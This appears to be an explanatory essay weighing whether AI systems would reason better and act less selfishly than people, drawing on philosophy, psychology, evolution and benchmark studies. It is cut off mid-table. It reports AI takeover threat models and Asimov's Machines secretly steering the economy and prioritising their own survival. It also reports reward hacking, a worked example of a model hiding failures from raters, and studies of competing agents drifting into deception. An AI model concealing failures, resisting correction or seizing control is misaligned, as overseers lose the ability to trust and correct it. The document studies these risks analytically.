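# Would AI systems be more rational and less greedy than people?

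## What does it mean to call a machine more rational or less greedy than a person?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as diagnosing an illness, drafting a contract or planning a budget. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some writers have argued that these systems would make better decisions than people, usually because they would reason more soundly and want less for themselves. Some of these writers also recommend handover, which means giving AI systems lasting authority over society's major decisions rather than only letting them carry out tasks.

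In *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher and psychologist Steven James Bartlett (2016) divides the human failings behind bad government into two lists that match these two reasons. The first covers intellectual limits, such as poor memory, factual errors and the inability to take in very complex information. The second covers limits of character, such as vested interests, weak control over emotion and an obsession with politics. Bartlett says AI has none of these limits.

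Showing that a machine is more rational than a person takes different evidence from showing that it is less greedy. A pocket calculator almost never makes arithmetic errors, but that doesn't make it fair-minded, and a generous person can be bad at weighing evidence. Both "rational" and "greedy" also have several meanings, and either word may describe a machine in one sense but not in others.

### Rationality

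Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's goals, whether or not the goals are good. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing.

A person is epistemically rational when their beliefs fit the evidence and their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, when a good forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about seven times in ten. A smoker who wants to quit but takes no steps to do so may know the statistics on lung cancer, and so be epistemically rational while failing instrumentally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a case that can show the reverse, in which someone wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle of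 petrol, believing it is gin. Mixing the drink is instrumentally rational given her belief, but if the smell should have warned her, the belief itself is epistemically irrational.

Responsiveness to moral reasons means changing one's aims because of good moral arguments. The same encyclopedia entry describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His belief is true and his means are effective, but he doesn't respond to the reasons against his aim.

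Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, shows where each sense belongs. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe the common view that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and U is how much the agent values it. Epistemic rationality governs P. Instrumental rationality governs the choice of the action with the largest total. The theory asks of U only that the agent's preferences be consistent, for example that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A philanthropist and a murderer can both meet that condition.

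Writing on AI often considers only the first two senses. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) applies them to a model that helps doctors with diagnosis. Reading the patient's data correctly takes epistemic rationality, and choosing the safest and most effective treatment takes instrumental rationality. This example assumes a decent goal, the patient's safety, but a system with the same skills could equally recommend the treatment that earned the hospital the most.

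Philosophers disagree about whether an agent like the madman is irrational or only wicked. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* distinguishes having coherent attitudes from responding to reasons. Someone who stakes their life savings on a horse race may be entirely coherent and still ignore strong reasons not to. Some philosophers, including John Broome, use the word "rational" only for coherence. Wallace and Kiesewetter's *Practical Reason*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several views of how morality relates to reason. Followers of David Hume tend to think a person's reasons depend on their motives, so someone who does not care about others may have no reason to treat them well. Others hold that practical reason is primarily about one's own long-term good, which often conflicts with morality. Followers of Immanuel Kant hold that rational agents impose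 the moral law on themselves whenever they act.

These positions differ on what tests can prove about a machine. If the Kantians are right, a fully rational machine would be moral, but no number of correct proofs or diagnoses could show that a machine was fully rational, because those tests don't examine its aims. If the Humeans are right, tests of reasoning can show that a machine is rational, but we couldn't infer anything about its aims from that. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, fits best with the Humean view.

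### Greed

In ordinary use, greed means taking or keeping more than a fair share at others' expense. Self-interest is the wider term for favouring one's own gain, and much of it is harmless. Haggling over a used car, for example, does not by itself make a person greedy. In discussions of AI, the word "greed" covers at least three kinds of conduct.

The most familiar form of greed is wanting gain for oneself, as an official who takes bribes does. Psychologists have found that this covers two distinct traits. Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022), in *Greed*, describe self-interest as giving one's own outcomes more weight than other people's, and greed as an insatiable desire for more, which need not involve other people. They cite two earlier samples, of 167 and 236 people, in which the two traits correlated at only 0.12 to 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Zeelenberg,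 Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling greed and self-interest*, ran three more surveys, the largest with 346 people, and again found the traits distinct. Similarly, a machine that doesn't favor itself over anyone else could still pursue a quantity without limit if its designers told it to make a number as large as possible and never specified how much would be enough.

People also call an agent greedy when it gathers resources in the service of any goal. J. Storrs Hall, a researcher in nanotechnology and AI, argues in the chapter *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that "any goal structure implies self-interest". If two agents could use the same resource and their goals are not identical, each advances its own goal further by controlling the resource than by leaving it to the other. Hall adds that this can happen even when both agents are programmed to pursue the good of humanity, since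 their specific goals may still differ. Two famine charities bidding for the only warehouse near a port are in this position. Neither is greedy in the ordinary sense, but the one that is outbid still goes without the warehouse.

The remaining use of "greedy" is for taking a sure small gain over a better later one. Psychologists study this as delay discounting, which *Individual Differences in Plate Wasting Behavior* describes as choosing a smaller immediate reward over a larger one that requires patience. Programmers similarly call an algorithm "greedy" if it takes whichever next step looks best without planning ahead. Suppose an agent discounts future gains by 10 per cent for every day of waiting. It values a payment of 100 in a week at 100 × 0.9⁷, or about 48, so it takes 50 today. If its goal was the largest total, it has made an instrumental mistake, but it has not necessarily left anyone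 else worse off. Among people, impatience and greed are only loosely related. In the data that Hoyer and colleagues reanalysed, greed correlated with impulsiveness at 0.24 in one sample, but in the other it had almost no relation to a measure of preferences over time.

Better reasoning would probably reduce some of these kinds of conduct and increase others. It should make an agent less impatient where impatience is a mistake, but also better at acquiring resources, because resources help with most goals. A report that a model is "less greedy than people" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which conduct the researchers measured.

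A machine can help someone take more than a fair share without wanting anything itself. Suppose a drug wholesaler uses an AI agent to raise its profit margin. The agent forecasts a shortage of an antibiotic, buys most of the regional stock and releases it slowly at a high price. The agent keeps none of the money and has no use for it, but patients go without the drug, and the wholesaler has taken more than a fair share at their expense.

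The wholesaler may not have intended this either, since "raise the margin" is an ordinary instruction. That makes it harder to say who was greedy. *Factors associated with the perception of greed* examines five factors that might lead people to see others as greedy: acquisitiveness, intention, immorality, injustice and harm to others. The antibiotic case clearly involves acquisition, injustice and harm, but intention is hard to find. Someone who judges greed by intention might not call the machine greedy, though what matters to the patients is what it did.

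In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) sees the same difficulty in corporations, which he counts as a kind of machine because they run on rules. He writes that the law requires a corporation to try to make a profit, and that corporations seem to have nothing like a conscience that would hold them to prevailing standards against their own interest. An AI system that faithfully serves a corporate owner adopts the owner's aims, even if it has no appetites of its own.

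### Where the claim comes from

The claim was familiar in fiction long before anyone could test it. In Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin argues that a robot would make the best possible civil executive because its built-in Laws would make it incapable of tyranny, corruption, stupidity or prejudice. The book's last story, "The Evitable Conflict", takes place in 2052, when four computers called the Machines direct the world economy. The First Law of Robotics forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Under the Machines, unemployment and famine have ended. War has ended too, because nations and factions no longer struggle for advantage, and no group can seize power to benefit itself while harming everyone else.

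Small errors then appear in the economy: a steel surplus, a canal two months behind schedule, a shortfall at a mercury mine. The World Co-ordinator suspects sabotage by a society of powerful men who resent the Machines. Calvin concludes that the Machines made the errors on purpose, to ease those men out of positions where they could do damage. She reasons that economic dislocation harms humanity and that destroying the Machines would cause the worst dislocation, so the Machines must put preserving themselves first. They also withhold the explanation because knowing it would hurt people. The Machines gain nothing for themselves but end up in complete control, so the story is as useful to opponents of the claim as to its supporters.

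In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall traces much human wrongdoing to traits that evolution favoured: self-deceit, which makes lying easier because the liar believes the lie; obedience to rank, which Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiments demonstrated by having a scientist tell ordinary people to hurt others; and short-term thinking, which comes with short lives. Hall hoped machines could be made without these traits. A machine might understand its own motives better than people understand theirs, and it could expect to live with the consequences of its acts indefinitely. In a later lecture, *Ethics for Machines*, he forecast that within 50 years AIs would be essentially the only really moral creatures.

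Yet Hall never treated this as automatic. He expected corporate AIs to start out "aggressive, opportunistic, and selfish". In the same lecture, he predicted strong evolutionary pressure towards self-interest once AIs began to help design their successors, since an AI inclined to promote its own ideas would pass more of them on to the next generation. His optimism depends on people building machines with a conscience from the beginning.

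Bartlett argues that human minds are poorly suited to governing. He points out that most people can hold only five to nine unrelated items in mind at once, and asks how they could grasp a world of 196 countries. He adds that group loyalty turns politics into a contest that people enjoy. In his view, AI would have greater capacity and no passions, and it would learn faster. When one self-driving car meets a new hazard, every other car on the network can learn from it at once, whereas human drivers mostly fail to learn from each other's crashes. The argument is much stronger on intellect than on character. A large memory addresses forgetfulness but not the vested interests of whoever builds the system and sets its goals, and Bartlett assumes the machine's impartiality without testing it.

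In *Should Politicians be Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2015), the journalist Hank Pellissier named vanity, revenge and sexual desire as the flaws that ruin leaders. He argued that an AI has no ego, no clan to avenge and no body to distract it. He put this case to Mark Waser, who was working on a programmable system of moral motivation. Waser agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning. He said that an AI short of time and computing power would need quick rules of thumb, which would work much as emotions do, and that an AI with a drive to improve itself would have an ego.

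Waser instead thought that people fail by letting one drive override another at the wrong moment, most often by putting a selfish or short-term drive ahead of the community's interests. He argued that an AI should be able to switch off its drives for reproduction, self-improvement and personal resources while in public office. He also noted that an AI has no moral sense trained by evolution, a disadvantage Pellissier had left out.

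### Possible, present or future

These writers move freely between three claims: that machines with these virtues are possible, that present models have them, and, most boldly, that future systems will have them. Pellissier predicts that AI "will not devote itself to personal vendettas" because it has no family or tribe, but that reason shows at most that a machine without vendettas could exist.

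A sound argument or a single working example is enough to show that machines could be more rational or less greedy than people. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* argues for this possibility on the grounds that people must accept the competitive motives evolution gave them but can design the motives of machines. It also calls for a broad political movement to regulate those motives, which would be unnecessary if machines had good motives by default.

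Claims about current models need measurements of named models on stated tasks at a stated date, with people doing the same tasks. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a range of models on established rationality questionnaires from several fields. The models, especially the larger ones, were highly rational overall, and they were more inclined to cooperate and more alike than people are. This is evidence for the claim as of September 2025, with two reservations. First, similar models are likely to share mistakes, which is a risk if many of them make decisions at once. Second, a questionnaire records only answers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a language model can produce text indistinguishable from human judgement through a process that is not itself judgement, and lists motivation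 and value among seven differences between the two. This may not matter to a user who only needs a correct answer, but it matters when someone infers from a cooperative questionnaire answer that the model will cooperate when running a business.

A forecast also needs a reason to expect the trait to survive changes in training, ability and ownership. Hall borrowed the mathematical idea of an invariant, a property that stays the same while the thing that has it changes. He suggested that an improving AI would be unlikely to discard its knowledge of economics, its ability to give trustworthy guarantees or its self-interest. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, the philosopher Colin Allen (2011) doubted the more hopeful forecasts of his day that superhuman machines would be essentially friendly. He thought friendly AI would require considerable scientific progress in several areas.

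All three assertions also leave open which people AI should be compared with. Bartlett compares it with American presidents and the voters who choose them, and Pellissier with Julius Caesar, Genghis Khan and Hitler. Both compare an imagined machine with some of the worst examples of human conduct. The average person is a sensible standard if AI is to advise on household budgets, and an expert is the right one if it is to replace a doctor or a judge. AI in government should be compared with people who hold power, but we can learn little about them from experiments because heads of state rarely take part.

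Comparing a model with the average person also hides how much people vary. Hoyer and colleagues note that greed appears to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so a model could be less greedy than the average person but greedier than millions of individuals. Courts, elections and audits also constrain people in office. Hall observed in a 2000 essay that the most murderous governments of the twentieth century were autocracies controlled by one person, and that liberal democracies, which relied more on rules, did far less evil. The fair comparison for a governing AI may therefore be a human institution with its checks in place, which is harder to outperform than one person.

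### How developers make a language model

Asimov's robots had Laws built into them, and Waser hoped to program morality from the top down. The present debate centres on large language models, which are programs that use billions of adjustable numbers to compute which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers shape these models' behaviour through training, usually in three stages, rather than by writing motives into them.

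The model first learns from an enormous body of human text, including books, websites and computer code. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next, so it is about 0.7 if that probability was a half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this a vast number of times. Hall predicted that AIs would "be constructed entirely of human ideas", from which people could pick the best. Developers filter the text, but it still contains misers and swindlers as well as philanthropists, and a model that predicts it well has learned to continue the words of all of them.

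Developers next train the language model on human approval. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the second model. Much of a model's helpful and courteous manner comes from this training. Approval is an imperfect guide to truth, though, because people sometimes prefer a confident or flattering answer to a correct one.

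In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that a computer can score automatically, such as solving math problems with known answers or writing programs that must pass a set of tests. Training strengthens whatever patterns led to high scores. Developers have used this method to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The method rewards instrumental skill directly, and it rewards accurate beliefs to the extent that they raise the score. But a program can pass its tests without doing what it was meant to do, and the model still gets the reward. If that happens often enough, the model may learn reward-seeking, which means acting to score well with whatever grades it, whether or not this serves its users or developers.

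## Why might a machine be less selfish than a person?

Developers decide what to reward when they train a model, whereas nobody decided what to reward when human beings evolved. Several writers infer from this difference that AI systems should turn out less selfish than people, where "selfish" means ready to gain at other people's expense. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Selfish conduct has often paid for human beings, both over the course of evolution and within a single life.
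2. Developers choose which conduct to reward in an AI system, and they can watch it far more closely than anyone can watch a person.
3. People and trained systems alike tend to acquire the traits that brought them rewards.
4. AI systems should therefore end up less selfish than people.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson writes that evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and that people still learn during their lives that subtler kinds of selfishness benefit them. Models, by contrast, go through a stage of training that rewards them only for seeming kind and helpful. Developers can also monitor a model constantly, while other people see only part of what a person does and nothing of what the person thinks.

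Davidson presents this as a rough note and has several reservations. Models first learn from text that includes selfishness and malevolence. As systems exceed human ability, developers may increasingly reward them for tricking people about how well they did. The shift from human approval to automatic scoring could also make later systems less kind. And a kind AI might still seek power, because power would help it do good.

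Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, uses the same contrast to argue for handover in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). The essay says that a "blind and morally indifferent evolutionary process" left people with only a modest amount of each virtue, whereas developers build AI with moral directives in mind and so face much less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous they could make it. Beyond this claim about what developers could do, the essay says that AIs are already nicer and friendlier than people. That needs measurements, but the essay offers only the impression that models answer high-stakes questions more reasonably than most people would.

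Adelstein would give power only to AI systems that had passed a series of tests, and acknowledges that some readers will think the friendliness of current models is a facade. He also warns that profit-maximising AIs with no moral aims could take control of most of the world's resources, and that without intervention, values will drift towards whichever ones spread most efficiently.

### No evolved drive to dominate

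An older argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on good training. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and pointed out that the goal itself must come from elsewhere. In his view, people who fear conquest by robots are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributed despots to natural selection acting on one species of primate, and found it telling that so few forecasters imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. His later chapter, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, adds that people use reason to beat rivals and accumulate resources because natural selection is a competition.

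In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun observe that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear ranking, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. If intelligence produced the drive for dominance, both sexes should have it. They argue that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never had to survive natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

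The animals are good evidence that intelligence alone does not create a wish to dominate, but something else could still create one in a machine. By the same reasoning, intelligence alone does not create generosity either. A machine with no wish to dominate might still gather resources for its task, as Hall argued of any agent with goals. Pinker also relied on a forecast that progress would be slow enough for engineers to correct faults at every stage, but progress since 2015 has been much faster than he expected.

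*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) applies the argument to current AI. People select AI for being useful, so its typical fault is sycophancy, or slavishly pleasing the user, and the more likely harm is that a chatbot reinforces someone's unrealistic beliefs. But a sycophantic AI will serve selfish ends if its user is selfish.

### What else evolution gave people

Selfishness can be an advantage in nature. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) notes that male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals so that the lionesses will mate again sooner. By one estimate, this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. But the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection has also produced care for relatives and cooperation with those likely to return a favour. A machine with no evolutionary past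 lacks these dispositions as well as the selfish ones, and Mark Waser had already counted AI's lack of a moral sense as a disadvantage.

Daily life also has mixed effects on selfishness. Davidson concedes that culture punishes selfishness increasingly well and that people have become nicer, and he calls lifetime learning a trickier comparison than evolution. So the origins of human selfishness explain why a machine might lack it, but any kindness has to come from the machine's training.

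### What developers reward

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that models trained on human writing will produce deceptive text wherever it fits the context, but he regards this as a kind of storytelling. A model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it will declare undying love in a romance. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that real deception requires a deceiver with something to gain, and that a language model has nothing at stake. He concedes that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. If an agent that handles invoices imitates a swindler, the customers lose money even if the agent gains nothing.

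Raters, for their part, can reward only what they notice. Davidson himself writes that this stage of training rewards models for "appearing nice and helpful". An invented example shows when appearance and conduct come apart. Suppose a model fails at part of a task. If it admits the failure, the rater gives it 0.4 points. If it hides the failure, it gets 0.9 points when the rater misses this and none when the rater finds out. With a probability *q* of detection, hiding earns on average

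0.9 × (1 − *q*)

which is more than 0.4 whenever *q* is below about 0.56. A rater who catches half of all hidden failures is therefore training the model to hide them. Detection gets harder as systems produce work that people struggle to check, so the argument from training depends on monitoring that keeps pace with ability. Davidson thinks "bootstrapping might work", presumably meaning that developers could use systems they already trust to check stronger ones.

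Developers can also watch a system closely without understanding it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that modern AI is largely opaque to its makers. They compare developers to breeders before genetics, who chose plants and animals by their visible traits. Breeders achieved a great deal this way, but new varieties of potato often turned out to be poisonous.

Developers' aims matter as much as what they can see. Breeders got meek dogs by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing, and they got fighting dogs by breeding the aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich stress that an AI weapon could be lethal and still count as domesticated, because people decide which versions to keep. Adelstein likewise worries that companies or governments will build AIs to promote their own narrow interests.

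### Competition between AI systems

Even a careful developer has competitors. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that, because it tends to produce selfishness, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three, since companies adapt agents to different uses, build new versions from old ones, and imitate whatever sells.

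Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean conduct that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. This is much broader than the ordinary meaning and can include an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job.

His mechanism doesn't require a wicked agent either. He imagines that most companies tell their agents never to break the law, while a few less responsible ones tell them only not to get caught. An agent under the looser rule has more options and will sometimes do better. As an invented example, suppose the two kinds start equally common and firms make 10 per cent more copies of the looser kind in each generation. Its share rises to 72 per cent after 10 generations and 99 per cent after 50. Now suppose regulators find and withdraw a fifth of the looser agents in every generation. Their relative growth rate falls from 1.1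 to 0.88, and after 10 generations they make up 22 per cent of the total. Selection can therefore favour either kind, depending on who selects and what they can detect.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from a verbal argument, when biology and economics have many formal models he could have used. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) is a first attempt at such a model. It also notes, in the optimists' favour, that people will decide, at least initially, which AI systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow.

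Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on that control. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, they argue, but people select for the traits they want, which may well include docility. Commercial competition doesn't have to undermine this control. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. They concede that AI has far more uses than an aircraft and so more ways to go wrong. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could evolve the selfishness he fears if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

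A clever AI might work out which traits people select against and hide them. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an AI that was already selfish would have a reason to do this, so the objection risks assuming what it is meant to prove. Their reply holds only if selfishness comes only from natural selection. An AI could first become selfish through human writing or badly designed rewards, and selection based on how AIs appear could then preserve that selfishness.

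Boudry also quotes and answers objections from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that farmers chose animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect human control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which is what gives people control over animals. Boudry replies that chess programs now far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control. The three also point out that many people can copy and modify open models, and that online platforms may favour agents that hold users' attention or evade filters, even if the original developer wanted docility. Boudry answers that medieval crops and dogs had thousands of breeders too, and that harm from an attention-grabbing AI would come from human profit-seeking, as it does with cigarettes. Boudry may be right about evolution, but this answer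 weakens the argument from training, because if later users select for conduct that harms other people, the original developer's good intentions no longer determine how the system behaves.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against a serious threat. Boudry thinks the principle has done harm elsewhere, for example by holding back nuclear energy, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. They still disagree about how near the danger is.

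Recent experiments give a little evidence about the effects of competition. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each answer earned 100 units of currency. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. The other market didn't charge for errors but charged one unit for each token, or fragment of text, the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

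Across ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent where errors cost money and fell from 37 to 10 per cent where text cost money, although nothing in the second market penalised correct answers. Agents that wrote less also got more sums wrong. None of the agents knew the payment rule, received feedback or had any memory, so they could not have planned the change. In a third set of runs, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy moved from 38 to 67 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Rewording the prompts does not by itself explain the fall to 10 per cent.

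Getting sums wrong is not selfish, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and length are correlated. The result still matters for the comparison with dog breeding, because people set the rules of this market and selected the agents, yet ended up with ones that no buyer of arithmetic would want. A badly chosen price was enough to cause this, without any agent escaping human control.

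*Evolving Deception* (2026) is more directly relevant to selfishness. It tested six AI agents in 50 scenarios where agents competed for bids and revised their own strategies as they went. Without constraints, the agents drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies could still succeed, and they increasingly played down or justified their deception. Because the agents were revising their strategies to win, the study is about the effect of competitive pressure on individual agents and offers little evidence about selection between them.

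Competition can also favour generosity. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game of giving over ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived to advise newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The study did not control for changes that arise without selection, but it gives reason to doubt that competition pushes every model the same way.

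### Who would seize power

Davidson points out that even if the average AI does turn out less selfish than the average person, an AI takeover of the world might still be worse than a takeover by a person using AI. Most people would never attempt one, so we have to compare the people who would seize power with the AIs that would, and both groups are probably worse than average. We also know roughly how much human values vary but much less about what future AI systems will value, so Davidson draws the range of possible AI values as much wider than the human range.

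The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. This example assumes that human and AI values each follow a bell curve on a scale where higher is better. Human values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1, while AI values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Any person or AI that scores below −2 seizes power.

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Share below −2 | Average score of those below −2 |
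|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| AIs | 1 | 3 | 15.9% | −3.6 |
| AIs with the human spread | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | −2.3 |

The line at −2 is two standard deviations below the human mean but only one below the AI mean, so a larger share of AIs falls below it, and some fall far below it. AIs are better on average, but the AIs that seize power are worse than the people who do. The last row shows that the wider spread is responsible, because AIs with the same spread as people would do slightly better even below the line.

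Davidson goes on to doubt this picture. The first reason is that whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects the law and other people's freedom and accepts correction, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. A takeover would therefore show that developers had failed to instil restraint, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to instil good goals.

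The result of the invented example changes if restraint decides who seizes power and correlates with good values at only 0.3 in both groups. The same 2.3 per cent of people and 15.9 per cent of AIs seize power, but those people score −0.7 on average for their values and those AIs −0.4, so the AIs now have the better values. Their average is worse than the people's only if the correlation is above about 0.45.

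Davidson also doubts that the range of AI values would be so wide. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and machines both recognise, and that developers will largely succeed in aiming systems at goals people would call good. He admits that greater knowledge can overturn values. Someone a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, and AI values could shift as far from ours, though human values could also shift if people stayed in control.

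People vary greatly in how moral they are, and Davidson expects those who seize power to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Doubling the human standard deviation to 2 in the original example would lower the average score of people below the line from −2.4 to about −3.1, more than halfway to the AI figure. People may also act from sadism or revenge, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. But he notes that many people are cruel as a means to something else, and a ruler who already had power and abundance would have less need for cruelty. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid enormous blunders that a person might make, although a person who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

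Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, though he regards both as serious risks. His view rests on guesses about how widely AI values will vary and how closely good values are linked to restraint. Nobody can measure either yet, because the AI systems in question do not exist.

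## Are today's models more rational than people, and does capability make them more reliable?

Researchers can at least test how well present AI systems reason. Psychologists were comparing human judgement with mechanical rules long before language models existed.

### Formulas and experts

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders paroled from Illinois prisons. For each offender, he counted how many of 21 facts experts considered favourable, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would succeed on parole. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting success, but much worse at predicting failure, and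 left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the field, there were about 20 such comparisons, and the formula had equalled or beaten the expert in all of them. Grove later pooled 136 studies of medical diagnosis, job success, bankruptcy, violence and many other subjects. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the expert in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. A clear difference means one at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct. In most of the studies the expert had all of the formula's data and more, and years of experience made little difference.

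Rules for diagnosing particular diseases have a weaker record against doctors. They often differ from doctors mainly in their threshold for diagnosing the disease, so a rule that misses fewer cases also tends to wrongly diagnose more people who don't have it.

When formulas predict better than people, it is seldom because they have better information. In a 1941 study that Grove and Meehl describe, hospital staff rated patients with schizophrenia on 30 points, many of them vague impressions, and a scale added up the ratings using weights fixed in advance. Of the patients who did not improve after electroshock therapy, the scale had correctly predicted the outcome for 85 per cent and the psychiatrists for 49 per cent. The scale relied on the same kind of clinical impressions as the psychiatrists, but always combined them in the same way.

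Inconsistency can make an expert predict much worse than a formula, even when both give the facts the same weights. Suppose the formula's predictions correlate with the outcome at 0.6. Mood, tiredness and the order of the day's cases also affect the expert's judgements, so that half of their variance is noise. The expert's correlation with the outcome is then 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42.

This advantage applies once someone has defined the question. Burgess chose to predict success on parole and drew up the list of 21 facts. His tally could not help a parole board decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison, and it would have given a prisoner the same score even if the prisoner had since lost the use of both legs.

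A language model is more flexible than a formula because it accepts almost any question in ordinary words. But it may answer the same question differently at another time or when the wording changes, so we can't assume it is as consistent.

### Testing whether choices are consistent

Economists test consistency by watching what someone buys as prices change. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a buyer with 10 to spend takes 2 apples and 4 pears. A basket of 4 apples and 2 pears would have cost only 8, so the buyer apparently prefers the basket with more pears. Then the two prices swap, and the buyer, again with 10 to spend, takes 4 apples and 2 pears, although the first basket would now cost only 8. A buyer who has stable preferences and likes having more fruit would not make both choices.

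The generalised axiom of revealed preference extends this to chains of choices. If someone's choices show that they prefer basket A to basket B, directly or by way of other baskets, they must never pick B when A would have cost strictly less. In 1967, Sydney Afriat published a proof that a set of choices obeys this axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced those choices.

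Real choices are rarely perfectly consistent, so researchers score them from 0 to 1 on the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how far the budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. The fruit buyer scores 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80 per cent of the budget. A trader could buy each basket for 8 in the market where the buyer rejected it and sell it to the buyer for 10 in the market where the buyer chose it, gaining 4 for every 20 the buyer spent.

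Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that such tests suit AI systems well because they need no answer key. A researcher can easily generate thousands of choice problems and check whether a model's replies are consistent with each other. Andrews also stresses that consistent goals can still be terrible. Consistency doesn't require thought either, since a program that always spends half of the money on each of two goods would pass.

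People often choose inconsistently. In one data set that *GARP-EFM* (2026) uses, 154 consumers each made 50 choices, and only 20 were consistent throughout. The average score across all 154 was 0.870.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices, and the researchers repeated this 100 times for each of four pairs of goods. They also gave the same kinds of task to 347 Americans. The table gives the average scores.

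| Choice between | People, standard wording | GPT-3.5, standard wording | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
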